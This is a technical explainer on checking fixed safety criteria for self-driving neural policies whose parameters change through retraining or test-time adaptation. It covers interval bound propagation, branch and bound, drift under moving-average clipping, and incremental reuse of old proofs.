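# Checking fixed safety criteria for driving models whose parameters change

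## What does it mean to check a fixed safety criterion when a driving model changes?

A self-driving car senses the road, plans what to do, and acts through steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers call the planning stage the driving policy. In a learned policy, a neural network takes in sensor data or a description of the scene and outputs a planned path or a control command. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds other stored numbers, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. This is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, written together as θ, and training sets them.

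Manufacturers keep changing a driving model's parameters θ. When a fleet runs into situations that were missing from the training data, engineers add examples and train further, and the next release has new parameters θ'. Requirements on the car, such as a minimum following distance, a forbidden manoeuvre or a maximum rate of serious failures, change far more slowly. A safety criterion is a requirement of this kind, set before the update. Any test or proof, however, concerns one particular network. If engineers established last month that the policy with parameters θ meets the criterion, and the car now runs on θ', it is not obvious how much of that work still applies.

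### The claim belongs to one set of parameters

Write the policy as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input. Choose a region D of inputs that matter and a set S of outputs that count as safe. The basic claim is then:

for every input x in D, the output f(x; θ) lies in S.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) organises its survey of the field around the claim that a network's output f(x) lies in a set S for every input x in a set D. The notation usually omits the parameters θ, because verification starts after training has finished and θ is fixed. This is harmless for a single release, but it hides the variable of interest in a sequence of releases. After an update from θ to θ', the claim is that f(x; θ') lies in S for every x in D. This is a claim about a different function, so the old claim neither implies it nor rules it out.

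Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, formalized this for automated driving as the problem of deciding whether the claim holds for the new network, given that it holds for the old one. D may also grow, since newly discovered situations enlarge the set of inputs that matter. Cheng and Yan start from the observation that fine-tuning can void an earlier result. Even a small update can do this if the old claim held by a thin margin, because ordinary training lowers an average error and contains no term for S that would protect the margin.

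The choice of D deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. When the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as speed and distance, D can be a simple box, but nobody can write down the set of all camera images of a motorway. Cheng and Yan worked with a one-tenth-scale car that steered from a camera. They recorded the smallest and largest values that appeared at an inner layer of the network over their whole data set, added a buffer, and took the resulting box as D. Whichever parameters the car runs on, their claim therefore covers only the layers after that point, and only while the inner values stay inside the box.

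### One rule, three kinds of criterion

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, gave probably the clearest example of a criterion fixed in advance. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of drivers' legal duty of care to one another. Its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and it specifies a minimum following distance.

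Take the worst reasonable case. The front car, at speed v_f, brakes at up to a_max,brake. The rear car, at speed v_r, needs a reaction time ρ, during which it may even be accelerating at up to a_max,accel. After that it brakes at a_min,brake or harder until it stops. The smallest gap that rules out a collision is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake),

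or zero where that expression comes out negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stands still, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. Comparing the two stopping points is enough. The formula takes the rear car to brake more gently than the front one, so from the moment their speeds are equal the gap only shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the very start or at the very end.

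Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 s, and the acceleration limit is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². During the reaction time, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.125 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The required gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m.

The constants reflect assumptions about other drivers as well as the car. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the guarantee no longer holds. Letting a_max,brake go to infinity removes that assumption by treating every car ahead as a stationary obstacle, but increases the gap in the example to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic would no longer flow, and they want regulation to set the values. The formula can serve as a fixed criterion because none of these constants belongs to θ. However,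 the reaction time describes the car itself, so a model update can change it. If an update brings a larger, slower network that raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 s, the required gap becomes 46.7 m even though the rule is unchanged.

The rule can appear in a safety argument in three forms, each requiring a checker to know different things. The first is a limit on outputs, which could require the policy to command braking of at least 4 m/s² whenever the gap is below d_min and the reaction time has passed. Like the basic claim, this limit applies to one input and its output at a time, and a checker needs only the network, D and S.

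Stated as a property of the car's motion, the rule is that the car never runs into the one in front. This property covers a whole trajectory, in which each command from the policy changes the car's position and therefore the policy's next input. A proof needs a model of how the car moves and of what other drivers may do, and Liu and colleagues leave such closed-loop questions out of their survey. The usual approach is to find an output limit strong enough to imply the motion property. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this by induction over time, showing that if the rear car responds as the rule requires every time the gap becomes unsafe, no collision can happen before the next safe moment, and so none ever happens. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for the RSS distances, for cars driving in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on.

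*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates the idea with a deliberately simplified car. Its position p on a line must stay positive, and its controller chooses the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. If every choice satisfies p + T·v > 0, then p is still positive at the next choice, and so it stays positive forever. With T = 0.5 s and the car 3 m from the boundary, any velocity above −6 m/s satisfies this condition. For a network controller, the condition is an ordinary output limit: for every p > 0, the chosen v must satisfy p + T·v > 0. For realistic cars, the corresponding condition is much more complicated and contains products of variables that most network checkers cannot handle.

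A safety criterion can also limit the failure rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes about one fatal accident per 10⁶ hours, and suggest that society will want one per 10⁹ hours from machines. Whether a model meets such a criterion depends on θ and on how often each situation comes up in traffic. The criterion doesn't forbid any particular output for a particular input. To show why θ matters, they suppose that engineers have validated a simulator by showing that a policy π has almost the same accident probability in simulation as on the road. The engineers then replace π with π', which with probability 10⁻⁸ does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may well not model that confusion, in which case its accuracy for π is no evidence about π'.

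A network can also meet an output limit but fail a failure-rate criterion, or the reverse. A policy may respect the limit everywhere in D and still crash too often, because the crashes happen outside D. Another may break the limit in a part of D that real traffic almost never reaches, and still crash very rarely.

### Checking an output limit on a toy controller

A controller with three parameters is enough to show how a check works. Let v be the speed at which the car closes on an obstacle and d the gap, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The brake command is

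b = a·ReLU(w·v − u·d),

so braking rises with closing speed and falls with distance. The parameters are θ = (a, w, u) = (1, 1, 0.5). The criterion concerns a car closing fast on something near: for every v in [0.8, 1] and every d in [0, 0.2], b must be at least 0.5.

D contains infinitely many points, so they can't all be tested individually. Interval bound propagation instead passes ranges of values through the network. Here w·v lies in [0.8, 1] and u·d lies in [0, 0.1], so their difference is at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. Neither the ReLU nor multiplying by a = 1 changes these positive values. The controller passes because its lowest possible brake command is 0.7, which is 0.2 above the required minimum.

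Now an update sets w = 0.7 and u = 0.8. The same steps give [0.56, 0.70] for the first term, [0, 0.16] for the second and [0.40, 0.70] for the output. The lower bound of 0.40 is below 0.5, but that alone doesn't prove a violation, because the true minimum might be higher than the bound. Evaluating the model at v = 0.8 and d = 0.2 gives a command of 0.40, so the criterion fails, even though D and S have not changed.

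The calculation is hardly more complicated for full-sized layers. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) track the midpoint μ and half-width r of each range. A layer with weight matrix W and added constants c turns μ into Wμ + c and r into |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The ReLU then acts on each end of the range separately. In the toy controller before the update, the midpoints 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.85 and the half-widths give 0.15, so the range is again [0.7, 1]. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

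A checker is sound if the claim is true whenever the checker returns "holds". It is complete if it confirms every true claim, given enough time. Interval bound propagation is sound because the computed range always contains every output the network can produce. Trying a handful of inputs and returning "holds" when none of them fails is complete but not sound. As *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out, this method confirms every safe network and some unsafe ones too. In the updated toy controller, the failing inputs fill a triangle in one corner of D, about 22% of its area. Five inputs drawn uniformly at random would all miss that triangle, and so pass the bad update, 28% of the time. In a network with thousands of input variables, the failing region can be much smaller.

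That 22% is itself informative. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counts the unsafe inputs instead of checking only whether any exist. This count is closer to a failure rate than an output limit is, but it becomes a failure rate only after each input is weighted by how often it occurs on the road.

### When intervals are too loose

In the toy controller the interval bound was exact, because v and d each enter only once and the ReLU stays switched on throughout D. Larger networks use the same input many times over, and interval arithmetic throws that connection away. Cheng and Yan give a small example with two inputs x₁ and x₂, both in [−1, 1.1]:

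n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁), n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃).

Intervals allow n₁ and n₂ to reach 3.1 each while n₃ is 0, which bounds n₄ by 12.4. The true maximum is 6.2. n₁ and n₂ cannot peak together, because n₁ is large only when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, and n₂ is large only when x₁ is low and x₂ is high. If the criterion requires n₄ to stay below 12, the network is safe but the interval check cannot confirm it. The check is sound but incomplete, so it can raise false alarms like this one.

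We can fix this by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero, so n₁ and n₂ give four cases. With both off, n₄ is 0. With only one on, n₄ is at most 2 × 3.1 = 6.2. With both on, 2n₁ + 2n₂ simplifies to −2x₁ − 2x₂, which is at most 4. n₄ therefore never exceeds 6.2, and the criterion holds.

Programmers call the general scheme branch and bound. The checker computes a quick-to-compute bound, splits the problem where the bound is inconclusive, and repeats. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes the search as ending when the bounds prove the property or when the checker finds a real violation in some piece. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier verification methods are special cases of the scheme. The drawback is that the number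 of cases can double with every ReLU that the bounds leave undecided.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best performers in the annual competition for such tools again combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The benchmark networks range from artificial test cases with about 100 parameters, through aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with 13,000 parameters and five inputs, to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The largest figure somewhat overstates what the tools can do, because some of the properties for that classifier concern a change to a single pixel, and the size of D matters as much as the size of the network. Results on six much smaller image classifiers, already trained with the aim of provable robustness, give a better indication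 of the computing time needed. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, left 2,994 of 60,000 checks on them unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. Those timeouts alone add up to about 830 hours of computing for one set of parameters per network.

A verification method can also be sound on paper while the program that implements it is not. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for an early-stage tool whose author reports a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Verifiers also analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the car's processor rounds, and the rounding depends on the precision and the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can therefore be sound for the exact network and unsound for the deployed one. Ordinary rounding hardly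 matters for a controller that passes by 0.2, as the toy did, but rounding matters a good deal for a deliberately manipulated network or a claim that holds only in the seventh decimal place. Strictly, then, the safety claim applies to θ together with the hardware and software that run it.

Once θ has changed to θ', engineers can respond in several ways. They can verify the new network again, perhaps reusing parts of the old proof. They can certify a whole region of parameter values beforehand, so that any update within it meets the criterion. They can place a fixed monitor after the policy to check each action and replace those that violate the criterion, whatever the value of θ. Or they can measure how often the updated policy fails, instead of proving a claim about every input.

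## How do driving models change their parameters while in use?

Engineers can retrain a driving model in a data centre and send the updated model to the cars as a software release, or the car's own computer can adjust the parameters during a journey, between one camera frame and the next. Waymo and Tesla, whose systems drive on public roads, describe updating their models through software releases. Updating between frames is still at the research stage, and researchers test it on recordings and in simulators.

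### Retraining before a release

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the robotaxi company updates its models. Automated tools find driving in the fleet's logs that needs improvement and label it. The company then retrains its models, tests them in simulation and evaluates them under its safety framework. Most of the learning happens in models too large to run in the car. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains large "teacher" models, then smaller "student" models that reproduce their behaviour, and only the students run on board. Safety-relevant updates must also meet the twelve acceptance criteria announced in Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

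Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also changes from release to release. Tessie, a third-party service that republishes Tesla's release notes, dates version 14.3.2 to 23 April 2026 (*Version 2026.2.9.8*, 2026) and version 14.3.8 to 26 August (*Version 2026.26.6.5*, 2026). If Tesla shipped every version in between, a new one came out about every three weeks. Both sets of notes list a changed training stage for the network and a rewritten compiler that makes reactions 20% faster. A release can therefore change θ, the car's arithmetic and its reaction time ρ.

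Retraining can change only some of a model's parameters. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fine-tunes three driving models. In the first, only the language model changes and the image encoder stays frozen. In the second, only the path planner changes. In the third, every parameter changes, but the image layers learn at a tenth of the normal rate. Frozen layers compute the same function as before, which helps when trying to reuse part of an old proof.

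A release also keeps θ' fixed until the next release, which leaves time to check it, and one check covers every car that runs it. Updates made on the car have neither advantage.

### Centaur: one gradient step before each plan

In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) presented what they describe as the first use of test-time training to improve end-to-end driving. They aimed to make the planner less uncertain about the scene in front of it, without anyone labelling the right answer. Their starting planner, Hydra-MDP, scores a fixed list of 8,192 possible paths and picks the highest-scoring one.

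Centaur first turns these scores into a measure of uncertainty. It samples 100 candidate paths and picks five of them as anchors: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right. Every candidate joins the nearest anchor, and the scores in each cluster add up to a total for that direction. Dividing by the grand total gives five shares p₁ to p₅, and the cluster entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅).

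If all five directions have equal shares, H is ln 5, or about 1.61. If one direction has 80% and the others 5% each, H is about 0.78. The clustering matters because the list contains many near-copies of some paths, particularly those that go straight. Minimizing entropy over the raw list would penalize a direction merely for having many similar paths.

The update then works as follows. After scoring a frame, the computer calculates the gradient of H, which gives the direction in parameter space in which H rises fastest. It stores this gradient in a buffer that holds four of them. Before the next plan, it averages the stored gradients g₁ to g₄ and takes a single step the opposite way:

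θ' = θ − η·(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)/4, with η = 0.0001.

The updates change only the score decoder, which turns the perceived scene into path scores. Since the buffer contains only past frames, separate hardware could calculate the gradients while the car plans. Sima and colleagues had not yet done this when they timed the planner. On a data-centre graphics processor, the planner took 244 ms per frame without updates, and variants of the method that updated at every frame took 312 to 357 ms.

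On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded real-world driving, Centaur raised the planner's overall score from 90.3 to 92.6, while the human drivers scored 94.8. The planner's score for keeping clear of imminent collisions rose from 93.9 to 98.0. The evaluation was open-loop, meaning that the path the planner proposed did not affect the input it received next.

H also has no term for safety. It takes the same value whether the 80% share belongs to the clear road ahead or to a sharp left into oncoming traffic. When Sima and colleagues treated H above 0.8 as a warning sign, they caught 62.8% of the frames in which the original planner failed outright. In the other 37.2%, the planner was wrong but fairly confident, so an update that increases confidence would help little.

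### P²-TTA: small updates that the car can reject

In November 2026, Fang, Cui and colleagues proposed a more cautious method, P²-TTA (perception–planning test-time adaptation), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. It adjusts the learned scales and shifts in selected normalization layers and freezes all other parameters. A normalization layer brings the values passing through it to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each by a learned scale and adds a learned shift.

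Based on Fang and colleagues' parameter counts, the method updates an average of 0.011% of parameters across the six models they profiled. In UniAD, the largest of the six, it updates 30,208 of 131.8 million parameters, or 0.023%. Fang and colleagues give the average as 0.11%, but the table behind that figure appears to be in parts per thousand.

At each frame, the method tries to reduce the sum of a perception loss and a planning loss. The perception loss is the average entropy of the model's yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an object is a pedestrian. Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1, so reducing this loss makes the model more confident whether or not its judgements are right. For the planning loss, the model processes the previous frame again and predicts where the car should be now. The loss is the squared distance between that prediction and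 the car's observed position.

An optimizer proposes new parameters θ' that should lower the sum. The method then clips each one to within a radius r of a moving average θ* of earlier parameters. Next comes an acceptance test: the clipped parameters replace the old ones only if they give a lower planning loss on the same past frame. Otherwise the old parameters return. Finally, the average moves a little towards whichever parameters won:

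θ*_new = α·θ*_old + (1 − α)·θ.

Fang and colleagues set r = 0.005 and the smoothing factor α = 0.8. On average, all this took 19.9 ms per frame.

In their tests, adaptation repaired only part of the damage from bad inputs. UniAD's predicted paths collide 0.29% of the time when the camera images are clean and 0.95% when they contain heavy random noise. Adaptation lowers the noisy rate to 0.72%, which reverses 34.8% of the increase but leaves the rate about two and a half times the clean one. Under the same noise, adaptation reversed an average of 36.4% of the increase in path error and 30.0% of the increase in collisions across six models, and 9.3% of the drop in NAVSIM score across seven planners.

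The averages for path error and the NAVSIM score somewhat overstate the method's benefit. For one model, noise had added only about 2 cm of path error, and the method removed 94.8% of it. The average for the other five models is 24.7%. Similarly, one planner with very little to recover raises the NAVSIM average from 5.9% to 9.3%.

The design of the tests limits the conclusions further. To measure path error and collisions, Fang and colleagues ran the models on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, and reset the parameters after each scene. The planner never controlled the car. On NAVSIM, the method updated the parameters once, before the planner produced its path, and they were reset for the next sample. The surrounding traffic did not react to that path. Waymo considers replay of recorded driving an insufficient test for this reason.

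Fang and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test with five models and ten simulated routes. Their figures add up to collisions on 33 of the 50 runs with noisy inputs and no adaptation, 28 with noisy inputs and adaptation, and 18 with clean inputs. Adaptation did not reduce collisions for two of the five models. Where they had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best driving score, so even this modest gain is probably slightly overstated.

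### Why the acceptance test is not a safety check

The acceptance test accepts or rejects an update by comparing a prediction about the recent past with the position the car reached. Suppose the old parameters, given the previous frame, predicted that the car would move 10.0 m, the new ones predict 9.9 m, and the car moved 9.8 m. The planning loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so the update passes. These losses don't depend on where the cyclist ahead is or on the path the car will take next. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not evaluate collision safety directly.

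In one experiment, the planning loss was the only objective and every update had to pass the acceptance test. UniAD's average path error under noise fell from 1.38 to 1.29 m, but its collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. The test is still useful, because removing it from the full method raised the collision rate from 0.72% to 0.96%. It makes the learning more reliable on average, but a safety criterion must hold for every version of the model.

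I would expect the test to be weaker on a real road.

In the nuScenes recordings, a human driver produced the observed motion, so a prediction that agrees with it is some evidence of good driving. A car that drives itself compares its prediction with motion it produced itself. If it plans to pass too close to a parked van and then does so, the prediction and the motion agree perfectly. The test also depends on knowing the car's position and heading accurately. With position errors of around 2 m and heading errors of around 5°, UniAD's recovery in path error dropped to 3.9%, and with twice those errors it disappeared.

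In *VANE*, a paper on robot arms, Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026) are more careful about when they apply updates. They keep each candidate update separate from the live policy and commit it only if later observations support it, so an untried update never controls the robot. However, the supporting evidence concerns predicted visual outcomes, not a fixed safety criterion.

### How a moving reference permits drift

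In P²-TTA, θ can drift far from the parameters that engineers originally tested, despite clipping, because the centre of the permitted range moves. Suppose that every accepted update puts a parameter at the top edge of its range, at θ* + r. The average then becomes α·θ* + (1 − α)(θ* + r), which is θ* + (1 − α)r. After n such updates it has moved by n(1 − α)r, and the formula puts no limit on this distance.

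With illustrative values of r = 0.001 and α = 0.99, each step moves the average by 0.00001, and 10,000 steps move it by 0.1, a hundred times the radius. At ten updates a second, that takes less than 17 minutes.

This is the worst case. If updates hit the top and bottom edges at random, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift after 10,000 steps is about 0.001. Real updates probably fall between these two cases. A lasting disturbance, such as an hour of fog, could keep pushing them in the same direction.

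Such a shift can make the toy brake controller from the previous section fail. The controller started with θ = (a, w, u) = (1, 1, 0.5) and a lowest brake command of 0.7, above the required 0.5. If a and w drift down by δ while u drifts up by δ, the lowest command becomes (1 − δ)(0.7 − δ). At δ = 0.1 this is 0.54, which still passes, but beyond δ = 0.127 the controller fails. Under the illustrative settings, the drift can get this large after about 12,600 steps, even though no single update moves a parameter by more than 0.001. Fang and colleagues' own settings allow a drift of 0.001 per step, so the controller could fail after about 120 steps.

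In their experiments, the resets limit drift, but the frame-by-frame results stop at frame 35. A motorway journey has no scene boundaries unless someone defines them. Clipping around the original parameters instead of a moving average would permanently cap the shift at r, but would leave the model less room to adapt.

### Adapting the plan with the parameters frozen

Some methods keep θ fixed and change the options the planner chooses from. *Expand-and-Prune* (Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues, 2026) does this for LAD-Drive, a planner that starts from 20 template paths and refines them. It adds 30 templates suited to the manoeuvres the planner currently rates as likely, plus up to five of the best paths from the previous frame. After a first round of scoring, it keeps 4 to 12 candidates, with more kept when the scores are close.

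In closed-loop simulation, this raised LAD-Drive's driving score from 68.2 to 75.9 and added 2.2 ms to each plan. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) also adapts without further training, by expanding a memory that guides the planner.

However, the model's behaviour can change even when its parameters are frozen. In Schmidt and colleagues' tests, 72.5% of the chosen paths came from the added candidates, which a safety result for LAD-Drive with its 20 templates does not cover. But the candidates can be treated as part of the input x, and the region D then has to include every set of candidates that the method can produce. This makes the claim harder to prove, but one proof can cover the whole journey because θ stays fixed.

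### What a check between frames must satisfy

If θ does change, there is very little time to check it. A car that plans ten times a second has 100 ms per cycle. Schmidt and colleagues measured total planning times of 22 to 95 ms for the planners they adapted, and P²-TTA's updates average 8 to 47 ms depending on the model. A 45 ms planner with a 20 ms update leaves 35 ms for the check, while a 95 ms planner leaves too little time even for the update. These timings come from different models on data-centre hardware, so they only roughly indicate how long the same steps would take in a car.

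Interval bound propagation takes about as long as running the network twice, or 90 ms for the 45 ms planner, which is too slow. Checking only the final planning layers would be feasible, since in LAD-Drive they take 6 ms. This might suit Centaur, which updates only the score decoder. It would not be enough for P²-TTA on UniAD, where 25,088 of the 30,208 updated parameters are in perception or shared layers. A complete verifier that runs for 1,000 seconds, the limit in the competition results described earlier, would take 10,000 planning cycles.

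Waiting for the check also delays the car's reactions. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, an extra 50 ms of reaction time increases the required gap by about 1.6 m. The car can avoid this delay by driving on the last approved parameters while the check runs in the background. Storing a spare copy of UniAD's adjustable parameters takes only about 120 kilobytes. But a check that takes ten seconds can then cover only one update in a hundred, and the adaptation takes effect ten seconds late.

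The number of versions is also a problem. Ten updates a second make 36,000 versions an hour in one car, less any that the method rejects, and every car in a fleet produces its own. To keep wrongly approved versions below one per 10⁹ hours in a single car, whatever share of the versions is unsafe, a statistical check's probability of approving an unsafe version would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is stricter than necessary, since a bad version that runs for a tenth of a second will usually harm nobody, but it shows why approving versions one by one with an ordinary test is impractical. A sound check never approves an unsafe version, and a certificate for a whole range of parameters would cover many versions at once.

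The check must also work without labels, because between frames nobody can supply the correct path or confirm that the object ahead is a pedestrian. The car can compute entropy and agreement with past motion, but the experiments above show that both can improve while safety does not. An output limit works better because it specifies the safe outputs S for every input in D before the car sets off. For the following-distance rule, though, the check still depends on the true gap to the vehicle in front. If an update changes the perception layers that estimate this gap, the policy can satisfy the limit according to the estimated gap and still follow too closely, so the check needs a distance measurement that the update cannot alter.

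## Can a proof about the old parameters be reused for the new ones?

Engineers can keep most of what a verifier computes on the way to its answer. A verifier that works layer by layer produces a range of values for every neuron. One that uses branch and bound produces a tree with a case split at every fork and a small finished proof at every leaf. Some verifiers first replace the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all of the original's, and engineers can keep that network too. When an update replaces θ with θ', these results don't yet prove anything about θ', but engineers can test whether they still apply, and the test may take much less computation than a new proof.

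Most of the research on this idea dates from 2020 to 2024 and uses small networks.

### Ranges for each layer

Cheng and Yan give a condition that looks at one layer at a time. Let R₁ be the stored range for the values leaving layer 1, R₂ the range for layer 2, and so on for a network with n layers. As before, D is the set of inputs that matter and S the set of safe outputs. The criterion holds for the new network if:

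- the new first layer sends every input in D into R₁;
- each new middle layer sends every point of the range before it into the range after it;
- the new last layer sends every point of Rₙ₋₁ into S.

This holds because every input from D has first-layer values in R₁, the next layer sends every point of R₁ into R₂, and so on until the last layer puts the output in S. Each condition involves a single layer, so separate processors can check them all at once. A layer that the update did not change needs no new check, because the old proof already covers it.

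The toy brake controller has θ = (a, w, u) = (1, 1, 0.5) and a required command of at least 0.5. Its hidden value, the output of the ReLU, actually lies in [0.7, 1], but suppose the engineers stored the wider range [0.5, 1.1]. After an update changes w to 0.8, the hidden value lies in [0.54, 0.80], which is inside the stored range. The last layer still multiplies by 1, so every value in the stored range gives a command of at least 0.5, and the update passes.

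If the update also changes a to 0.95, the reuse check fails, because the last layer now turns a hidden value of 0.5 into 0.475, which is too low. The controller is still safe, since its hidden value never falls below 0.54 and its lowest command is 0.95 × 0.54 = 0.513. The check failed only because it included hidden values below 0.54, which the new network cannot produce.

The width of the stored range affects which parameter changes the old proof can cover. The range [0.5, 1.1] used the whole safety margin for changes to the first layer and left none for the second. With a stored range of [0.53, 1.1], both changes would have passed, since 0.95 × 0.53 is 0.5035. With the exact range [0.7, 1], even the change to w would have failed. Engineers therefore have to guess, before they train the next version, which layers will change most.

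The layer-by-layer condition can also fail when the parameters have not changed, if the stored range for one layer does not follow from the stored range for the layer before it. In the earlier example with neurons n₁ to n₄, splitting into cases showed that n₄ never exceeds 6.2, but the separate ranges of n₁, n₂ and n₃ allow 12.4, so the condition would fail with a limit of 12. Cheng and Yan also prove a version in which each check spans several layers. For a six-layer network, engineers could keep only R₂ and R₄ and check three blocks of two layers each. Longer blocks cause fewer false alarms but take more work to check, and checking the whole network as a single block is ordinary verification.

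When one layer's condition fails, the verifier can compute a larger range for that layer and carry it forward. If it falls back inside a stored range at a later layer, the old proof covers the rest of the network. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, provide some indirect evidence that this can happen, though they changed the image and kept the network fixed. They compared the ranges produced by any change inside a 2 × 2 patch with those produced by a small change to every pixel of the same image. The patch ranges lay inside the others in 61% of cases at layer 1 and 83% at layer 5. They think this is partly because ranges get looser as they pass through the layers, which helps with containment but makes the final proof harder. If an enlarged range never falls back inside a stored one, the verifier has to work out whether the network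 can really reach the extra values. At worst, this begins at the first layer and the whole network needs verifying again.

Cheng and Yan tested the approach on their one-tenth-scale car, whose network outputs the horizontal position of the next waypoint. They verified only the layers after the convolutions (the early layers that filter the image) and froze the convolutions during fine-tuning so that D stayed the same. Starting from one verified network, they fine-tuned four more in succession and re-checked them in 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original time. These figures count only the slower of two halves checked in parallel, so re-checking on a single processor could take up to twice as long. The 0.16% figure in their introduction is for enlarging D while keeping the parameters fixed. All the updated networks were safe, so the experiment didn't measure how long the method takes to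 reject an unsafe one.

A similar theorem covers simplified networks, which the experiment did not use. The old proof also applies to the new network if the old simplified network's possible outputs over D include every output of the new network.

### Trees of case splits

Branch and bound spends much of its time finding out which ReLUs to split, and a small update probably won't change the answer much. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses this observation in a tool called IVAN. IVAN keeps the old tree, recomputes the bound at each leaf with the new parameters, and splits further wherever the bound doesn't prove the criterion. This is sound whatever the update, because every fork divides the inputs into those that switch a ReLU on and those that switch it off, so the leaves always cover all of D. It is also complete, since IVAN can keep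 splitting until the bounds are exact.

IVAN also removes splits from the tree that improved the bound too little in the old proof, measuring each split by the worse of its two branches. When it has to make new splits, it prioritises ReLUs whose splits worked well in the old proof. In a worked example with four ReLUs, verifying the new network from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Reusing the old tree takes five, one per leaf, and removing one poor split reduces this to three.

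Ugare and colleagues prove that when only the last layer changes, the old tree needs no new splits if the change stays within a limit. With a single output, that limit is the proven margin divided by the largest Euclidean norm of the values entering the last layer. The toy controller has a margin of 0.2 and a largest hidden value of 1, so the limit allows the parameter a to fall from 1 to 0.8. The parameter could actually fall to 0.714 before the controller failed, so the limit is safe but somewhat strict.

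The tests of IVAN used image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons and ACAS Xu, a family of 300-neuron networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The updates rounded the networks' weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. On the image classifiers, IVAN cut total verification time by a factor of 1.9 to 4.4 after 16-bit rounding and 1.3 to 2.0 after the coarser 8-bit rounding. On ACAS Xu, the factors were 9.5 and 3.1. The speedup was largest for hard cases, including one where the proof time fell from 75.5 s to 1.7 s because IVAN shrank the proof's tree from 345 nodes to 28.

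Rounding changes the weights only slightly, so Ugare and colleagues' tests with random changes to every weight are more informative about retraining. With changes of 2%, IVAN was faster than starting from scratch on all five image classifiers, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five, and on the worst it took about 1.75 times as long, because the old tree led it to split in the wrong places. Ugare and colleagues argue that even changing every weight by 2% is a bigger disturbance than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true of a light adjustment, but retraining the whole model on new data could easily change the weights more.

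### Contradictions in a constraint solver

A constraint solver instead writes the network as equations and inequalities, adds the condition that the output is unsafe, and searches for values that satisfy all of them. If none exist, the criterion holds. The solver also splits on ReLUs, and it finishes a leaf of the resulting tree when the constraints there contradict each other.

Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, reuse these contradictions. In their example, a network outputs y = 0.4·x₅ + 0.6·x₆, where x₅ and x₆ are the outputs of two ReLUs, and the solver searches for a violation, which is an input that makes y at least 0.3. When the first ReLU is on and the second is off, x₆ is 0 and the constraints limit x₅ to at most 0.4, so y is at most 0.16 and this leaf contains no violation. If an update raises the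 first weight from 0.4 to 0.5, y is still at most 0.2 and the contradiction still holds. If the weight reaches 0.75, the upper bound on y rises to 0.3 and the contradiction no longer holds.

Their solver, DeepInc, tightens the bounds at each old leaf using the new parameters and checks whether the contradiction still follows. If it doesn't, the solver resumes an ordinary search from that leaf. If the old network had a violation, DeepInc first searches the leaf where the violation was found, then the leaves the old search never reached, starting with the nearest. Yang and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete.

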